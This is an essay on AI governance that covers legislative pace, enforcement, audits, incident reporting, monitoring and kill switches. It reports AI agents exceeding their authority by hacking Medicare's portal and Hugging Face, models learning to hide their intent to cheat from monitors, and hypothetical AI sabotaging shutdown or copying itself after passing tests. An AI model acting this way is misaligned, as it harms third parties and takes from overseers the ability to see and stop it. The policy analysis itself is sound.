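In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, homes, jobs and businesses have come to depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". He used the car as an example. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could not have shown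 that cars would reshape cities, and the cities had already changed by the time anyone could.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting wouldn't solve this problem, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. A government that followed his advice might use AI in its welfare offices but keep enough trained staff to run them without it. This approach is sensible for harms that build up gradually, such as dependence on AI.

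His dilemma fits superintelligence less well. People have predicted its dangers for decades, but early on they lack evidence strong enough to persuade a legislature. Controlling it late might also be impossible, rather than just expensive and slow.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave two reasons for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting them. For instance, an American privacy law of 1986 let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, so an email left on a server for six months looked abandoned. The rule made little sense once people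 kept their mail for years, but Congress left it in place.

To keep up with AI, a legislature needs both foresight and speed. If it could foresee every harm, it would escape Collingridge's dilemma but might still act too slowly, and even a very fast legislature might not know what to prohibit.

### Putting numbers on the gap

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should manage about half the software tasks that take an expert two hours. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) put the doubling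 time since 2024 at 89 days, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, is a good example of how long legislation takes. The table counts doublings from the day the European Commission proposed the Act.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since proposal | Doublings at one per 7 months | Doublings at one per 4 months |
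|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 63 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2028 | 87 | 12.5 | 21.8 |

Between the proposal in April 2021 and the start of enforcement, the slower rate of one doubling every seven months gives nine doublings, or a horizon about 500 times as long. The faster rate of one every four months gives almost 16 doublings, or a horizon nearly 60,000 times as long. The true number should be somewhere in between, because the faster rate applies only to recent years. Using the slower rate until the end of 2023 and the faster rate after that gives about 12 doublings, or a horizon roughly 5,000 times as long.

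This year the EU postponed the last two dates in the table from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. For hiring and similar uses, the postponement alone adds 16 months, enough time for four more doublings at the recent rate.

METR (2026) says the error bars on its horizon estimates have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and a model from late 2025 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%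 in every version.

Even an accurate doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete wouldn't measure how outdated a law is, partly because some doublings require less improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

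The other reason is that a law goes out of date when its categories or duties no longer fit, which may have little to do with how capable the models are. A statute against fraud applies whether the swindler uses a frontier model or a typewriter. But a single new product can open a gap in a law within months, as one did in Europe.

### How Europe revised its law halfway

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications. A model that can write a poem, screen job applications and find flaws in software has no single intended purpose, so the draft's categories did not fit it well.

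Governments noticed the gap before most of the public did. The EU's Council began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, and it agreed its version of the AI Act six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups.

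The December 2023 compromise on the EU's AI Act applied documentation and copyright rules to every general-purpose model. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The EU AI Act's slow passage had an advantage. If the EU had passed the original draft quickly, it would have had to amend the law to cover the models that now matter most. But this was partly luck, since ChatGPT arrived while the Act was still being negotiated, and the next important change may arrive just after a vote. Long negotiations also give companies and governments another chance to weaken a law.

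### Laws that can change faster

A legislature can set the goals and let an agency revise the details. Cambridge did something like this when it tied its gene-splicing law to the NIH guidelines, and the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new Act. But agencies can be slow too. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal agency for workplace safety took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, longer than the AI Act took from proposal to enforcement. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An AI agency would need broad, explicit powers and simpler procedures than most American agencies have.

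Legislators could also write duties that take effect automatically when a model reaches a specified level of capability. Hibbard proposed a rough version of this in 2005. He wanted campaigners to watch the AI that traders and armed forces were paying for, and to demand regulation as it passed the level of human intelligence. But somebody has to decide when a model has reached the specified level, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

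Legal thresholds based on what a model can do could be hard to enforce. Anthropic's own safety policy, for example, has an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a reviewer with access to confidential data can say only that a crossing is plausible, a court would struggle to convict a company of ignoring a legal threshold. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a more efficient training method can produce a dangerous model that falls below a computing-power threshold. It may be best to use computing power to decide which models inspectors examine, and to let the inspectors judge which ones need stricter rules.

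An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but it favours whoever gains when the law lapses. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. An AI company that disliked a five-year safety law could likewise lobby for delay until the law expired. Strict limits that stay in force until legislators vote to loosen them would be safer, but that durability would also make them harder to pass.

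Emergency powers are the fastest remedy once officials know there is an emergency. In March 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, but they had let it keep flying for more than four months after the first. With AI, even the developer may not know what is happening. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ended on July 13, and OpenAI took another week to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. An emergency order would have been no use during that week. If officials can halt a model on suspicion, they will act sooner, but they could abuse that power, so it should lapse within weeks unless a court or legislature confirms it.

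### Slowing AI down instead

The number of doublings during the making of a law is

*N* = *L* / *D*,

where *L* is the time the law takes and *D* is the doubling time. A law that takes 63 months while AI doubles every four months sees almost 16 doublings. Making the law in half the time would cut that to about eight, and so would slowing AI to one doubling every eight months. A campaigner who gives up on a faster legislature can therefore try for slower AI.

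Calls to slow AI development became common in 2026. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, many insiders warned about AI in September, after AI agents acted in ways their handlers didn't intend. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

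Others wanted a complete stop. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on October 20, with partners including a nurses' union and climate groups. Irreplaceable began its larger, freeze-style campaign in December. About 150 people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in November, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report. The protesters wanted the United States and China to ban superintelligence by treaty. In London, hundreds marched for a pause. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports a United Nations scientific panel's warning that existing safeguards can't keep pace with AI.

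*Irreplaceable* suggests that a pause would buy Congress time, but unless developers pause voluntarily, Congress would first have to act quickly to pass one. That might still be easier than passing a full safety law, because a pause can be short and simple. Congress's record in autumn 2026 isn't encouraging. In September, Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the session after them. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance before the vote was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

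More than two dozen researchers proposed in October to build the pause into hardware. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and make chips that can only run existing ones. One of the researchers is William Fithian, the critic of METR's chart, which shows that someone can doubt the chart and still take the danger seriously. People could keep using the AI they have, and legislators would get about twice as long as the AI Act took. However, the pause would be less democratic because it is designed to be hard to reverse quickly, even if voters changed their minds.

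Some opponents of slowing down AI think the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign is a misguided model. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict on that campaign, "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". A more serious objection concerns rivals. One of the San Francisco protesters said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. He concluded that there must be a treaty. Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible can accept the same premises and conclude that the United States should keep going.

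A pause also delays any benefits the next models would have brought, including new medical treatments. And if companies buy more computers during the pause, AI may advance rapidly when it ends, leaving legislators with less time than a steady pace would have given them. This second objection is much weaker against a pause on chip production.

### Fast invention, slow adoption

All this assumes that the law has to keep up with the best models, which *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes. The paper distinguishes between inventing new methods, making useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. The methods may advance quickly, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organizations can change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign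 buildings and jobs around the new motors. Hospitals and banks have even more reason for caution, since their mistakes have serious consequences and regulators watch them.

They also distrust benchmarks. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and they think governments should prepare to absorb shocks instead of restricting the technology to prevent a superintelligence that may never come.

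If AI is adopted slowly, legislators have far more time than the table suggests. For example, an AI hiring tool can't discriminate against many people until many employers use it. But legislators may still act late, as they did with social media.

A larger problem is that some dangers arise before customers adopt a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Developers can also use a new model for their own research as soon as it finishes training. If AI speeds up AI research, progress inside a few companies could accelerate while hospitals are still deciding what to buy.

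### How much AI research AI now does

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training didn't explain the change. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

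Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts this drawback, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He may be right, but lawmakers then have to decide how urgent the problem is without seeing most of the best evidence.

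Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even if it were true, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. If AI does a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12).

With *s* at 55%, the overall speedup is about 2. Even if AI did that 55% infinitely fast, the speedup would rise only to 2.2, because the people doing the other 45% would limit the overall pace. If AI did 90% of the work at 12 times the speed, the speedup would be 5.7. The future pace therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn the tasks that people still do.

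So far AI does badly at some open-ended tasks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models struggle with such tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents performed on real work inside the company. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of jobs that involved launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

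Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because a system that finishes nearly half its three-hour tasks can still be unreliable on short ones. A researcher who can check the result and try again may find such a system very helpful, but a company that wanted to leave it unsupervised would have to wait for a more reliable one.

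Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on staff and experiments, so both findings could be partly true. AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading companies. It is much less certain that this speedup will compound, with each model building a better one faster than the last. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but said it wasn't confident about that.

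### How long Hibbard's interval is

Hibbard's condition concerned the time between when intelligent machines begin to affect public life and when their intelligence explodes. If that period began with ChatGPT, it has lasted four years so far. In that time, the EU finished a law and began to enforce part of it, while Congress passed no general law on frontier models.

Forecasts of how much time lawmakers have range from months to decades. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety is much better. Thezvi himself thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a substantial possibility, but less likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades. Another law made at the AI Act's pace would enter into force in spring 2030, which would be far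 too late if Christiano's forecast is right but early if Narayanan and Kapoor's is.

Legislatures can act quickly. California's SB 53 went from introduction to taking effect in about a year. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it, because the markets were visibly falling. Much of the delay in AI law comes from disagreement about whether there is an emergency. A visible disaster could end that disagreement, but if the disaster were a loss of control over AI, a law passed afterward would come too late.

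Hibbard hoped that a superintelligence's long contact with the world would be hard to conceal. Developers now know about new models well before the public does. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic completed three training runs whose models it still hadn't released when METR's report came out. Outsiders learned about them because the company had invited METR in. The public therefore has less time to respond than developers do. OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development, which would narrow this gap.

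The same blogger advises against any plan that works only if superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only if it doesn't. A law with strict duties that begin when models reach a defined level of ability could work in either case, if legislators passed it now and inspectors could measure that level. It would impose little burden if AI stalled, and if AI advanced quickly, the duties would take effect without another vote. Voters would have to accept the limits before seeing the harm, as people in Cambridge did with gene splicing.

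## Whether rules on AI can be enforced

A law passed in time can still fail if nobody notices when a developer breaks it. Hibbard's fifth premise is that governments can enforce limits on companies, AI systems and developers in other countries. He expected regulated AI systems to help find illegal projects, but for now officials, auditors and courts must do this work. They have the most experience enforcing rules on companies, which have bank accounts and employees who can testify.

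### How a rule reaches a company

Suppose a law requires AI developers to report every cyberattack their models carry out. The developer has to notice the attack and report it. An agency then checks the report by questioning employees, reading the model's records or testing the model, and decides whether the developer broke the law. If the developer did, the agency fines it or asks a court to, and the developer can contest the decision before a judge.

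A company that cared only about money would compare what it saves by breaking the rule with the expected penalty, which is

chance of detection × chance that the case succeeds × size of the fine.

If officials notice one violation in five and win half their cases, a violation that saves a company $50 million pays off unless the fine is over $500 million. Companies also worry about their reputations, and many of their employees would refuse to hide an attack. Still, doubling the chance of detecting violations deters companies as much as doubling the fines.

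The table shows these steps for Europe, three American states and the White House accord of September 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have copied California's SB 53. Illinois also requires outside audits.

| Step | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | To the European Commission | To the state | To a committee of the company's own board |
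| Inspection | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | Outside auditors, in Illinois | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Finding | The Commission decides | State officials decide | The board committee decides |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In California, up to $1 million per violation | None |
| Court | The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice | In California, the attorney general has to sue | None |

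Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine a general-purpose AI model's source code, bring in outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The AI Act's biggest gap is that it mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code of practice under which developers should also assess risks during development, but signing is voluntary.

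*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, the way American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that models make a poor target because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. Rules for the company could also cover what it does with a model it never sells. The weakness is that these rules might miss a small company with an efficient training method.

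Audits can make up for a government's shortage of inspectors if the auditors are honest. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied how to make them more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit law should therefore prevent developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. That may not be enough, because judging a safety plan is much harder than measuring pollution, and few people outside the industry know how to do it.

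The White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and have board members oversee the results. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

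A signatory that falsely tells customers it keeps these promises might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue deceptive claims. But the offence would be the false claim, so a company could avoid it by making none. The accord may matter more as a draft for later law. It includes a promise that models won't hack systems in unintended ways, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company that has signed this will find it harder to call the same steps unworkable when a legislature proposes them.

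### The Medicare breach

In a June 2026 test, OpenAI gave an internal agent questions about medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Most of the dates below, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

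| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
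| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

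Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first said OpenAI would face legal consequences, as Combs reported in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026). By November that looked unlikely. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news article, adds that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody, including the government, which was the victim, had formally reported a crime.

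Criminal law also fits such a case badly. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI says nobody did. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies shouldn't be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded." One of the 18 recommendations the government accepted on November 10 is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would be guilty if its model did harm that the developer hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

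The government also plans a safety regulator, mandatory incident reporting, and a bill in 2027. If developers had already been required to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks earlier than it did, but the agent's break-in would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days. The government's own systems had missed it. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

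A duty to report incidents works only if the company looks for them. It can also discourage looking, since a company that never searches its records has nothing to report and so can't miss a deadline. The Australian review suggests protecting developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses. American aviation regulators have similarly waived some penalties since the 1970s for pilots who report their own mistakes. The protection for developers would have to be narrow, or companies could use prompt reports to excuse careless testing. Australia is also considering a duty to keep security controls in place throughout development, which would make failing to look for incidents a violation too.

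The definition of an incident also matters. California's law mainly covers cases in which somebody gets hurt or the risk of a catastrophe clearly rises, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report a break-in like this one there. Albanese himself called the break-in's direct consequences minor, but reports of minor incidents help regulators learn about a problem before it becomes serious.

### Who would do the checking

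Australia wants its AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, to test models independently. The institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anybody had told it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, supports independent testing but asked about the testers, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports no answer.)

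The United States has similar problems. Its centre for evaluating models has changed its name twice, and the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent staff and leadership changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The firm also expects questions about staff and budget cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would use that agency to order a company to restrict or shut down a system. State attorneys general have been more active, and several new ones campaigned on AI. They can demand documents and sue under consumer protection laws, but few are likely to have the staff to test a frontier model.

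OpenAI's own search for incidents gives an idea of how much work is involved. Information Age reports that the company was using about 7,000 specialized processors and spending over $500,000 a day to review some 50 petabytes of records, or more than $180 million a year at that rate. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, had roughly 125 employees in 2025, many of whom had other duties.

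Inspectors can catch common misbehaviour by reading a random sample of runs. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but that chance falls to 0.03% if the rate is one in ten million. The Medicare breach turned up in a review of billions of runs, so random checks would almost certainly have missed it. Inspectors could instead test the company's search by planting records of fake attacks among the real records and counting how many the company finds, much as airport authorities send testers through security with dummy weapons. This needs far fewer people than a full review, but it also needs legal access to the company's systems, which neither the accord nor most of the state laws provide.

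### Seeing what an AI system does

Fines don't deter an AI system, so a law can bind one only through people who can see what it does and stop it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes this a condition for giving an AI any role in government. People must be able to correct the AI or shut it down without needing more skill than they have, and this ability must be guaranteed technically as well as by law.

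In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their agents had exceeded their authority and got into other organizations' systems. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. The companies found many of these cases themselves by reviewing their records, and both paused some training or testing while they improved their controls. This is encouraging because people could still see what the agents had done and could stop them, but they often saw it weeks or months later. Outsiders know mainly about the incidents that companies found and chose to disclose, so nobody can say what share of all incidents these are.

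Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and reading it could speed up detection. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. OpenAI also found that penalizing a model for writing down its intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing the intention down. It advised developers to use the reasoning only for monitoring.

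That advice could become a legal duty. Developers would have to keep the reasoning readable, store it, and show it to inspectors. Inspectors would then have some evidence about a model's motives, which Hibbard most wanted to regulate, but it would be far from proof because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its choices. A company might also someday get better performance from models that don't reason in words at all. A law banning such models would sacrifice some performance to preserve oversight, and companies in countries without the law would have an advantage.

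The monitoring also depends on AI, because no human staff could read so much text. Rost argues that delegation normally works because people can judge how their agents perform, and that this relationship may reverse when the agent understands them better than they understand it. Using one model to watch another postpones this problem, as long as the monitor is trustworthy. Two models from the same developer with the same kind of training may share a fault, so a regulator would do better with a monitor from a different developer.

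### What a stop switch would do

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require companies to carry out the government's orders. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would apply to systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year.

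Such companies would have to be able to reject new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual abilities, or shut the whole system down. The homeland security secretary could order these steps if an AI's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. The secretary could also order them after signs of lost control, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors. Each order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and officials could verify compliance with audits and visits. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so even the higher fine would leave it most of its revenue.

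This would work best against a model that runs on its developer's own computers and does harm that people notice quickly. It would fail in several situations.

People may not know there is anything to stop. The Medicare agent, for example, had finished its work long before anyone at OpenAI looked. The revenue and customer criteria might also exclude a model that a company uses only internally, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved internal tests. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work better here because they cover internal use.

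A kill switch is also useless against copies the company doesn't control, such as stolen models and open-weight ones. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centres: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that even a company's own systems can be spread over data centres in several countries, with backups designed to keep them running.

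Officials might hesitate to use the switch even when it works. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, shutting it down will certainly cause harm, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. To limit the disruption, the bill lets the government make developers move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. That helps only if the earlier version is safe and someone has practised the move. Sorota's clerk, who has forgotten how to overrule the computer, would also need practice.

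Rules are hardest to enforce on an AI system that resists being shut down. Under the bill, sabotage of a shutdown order is one of the grounds for issuing another, but by then the company has good evidence that its switch may not work. To be useful against such a system, a switch would have to operate outside its reach, for instance by cutting power to the building, and inspectors would have to test it on every new model before release. Even that might fail against a superintelligence, which could behave well in every test and act only after copying itself elsewhere. Most of the experts in the Indian Express' account consider kill switches impractical.

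Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a mandatory shutdown switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would do only what was required rather than compete to be safer. That can happen with any minimum standard, and it is a reason to update the standard. It would be a stronger reason not to have one if competition had already produced reliable controls. California's governor seems to have become more favourable to the idea. In 2024 he vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, but in September 2026 he asked a panel of experts to consider one.

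### Developers in other countries

In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted plans for preventing a disaster by how many people have to cooperate. Some plans need everyone, so a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country or most members of a legislature. The rest need only a few people with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. He considered the first kind unworkable. He thought a majority plan could succeed if campaigners had decades to build a movement, but he put more hope in a small group that would solve the technical problem.

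A majority can pass the law that Hibbard's plan needs, and that is enough for dangers that a country can deal with alone. But if any single developer could build a machine that endangers everybody, the plan succeeds only if no one anywhere builds it. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international treaty against superintelligence, so he evidently no longer thinks that a small group can solve the problem in time.

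How bad this is depends on how many developers could build the machine. An American law would reach further than most, since the leading developers are American. Australia can threaten OpenAI with fines or the loss of Australian customers, but it can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without OpenAI's permission or American help.

Open-weight models reduce the reach of any national law. In late September 2026, the leading model scored 58 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored about 46 by Xiaomi's own account. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the lag at about a year. If the lag is still a few months, an American law that stopped development at some level would keep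 models of that level out of general circulation only for months. The delay might be somewhat longer, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' work and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped.

### Chips and the people who sell them

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore track where large numbers of chips go. Enforcing rules on AI would then require cooperation mainly from those governments and China, which is building its own chip industry, rather than from every country. But as training methods improve, a given level of ability requires fewer chips, so tracking them becomes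 less effective over time.

Rules on AI sometimes fail because lawmakers leave loopholes in them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but according to Lau and colleagues, Chinese developers could still rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026.

A government can also reverse its own policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including some with links to military suppliers. That is roughly four times as many as xAI's Colossus, one of the world's largest training centres, had in 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since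 halted H200 shipments to China.

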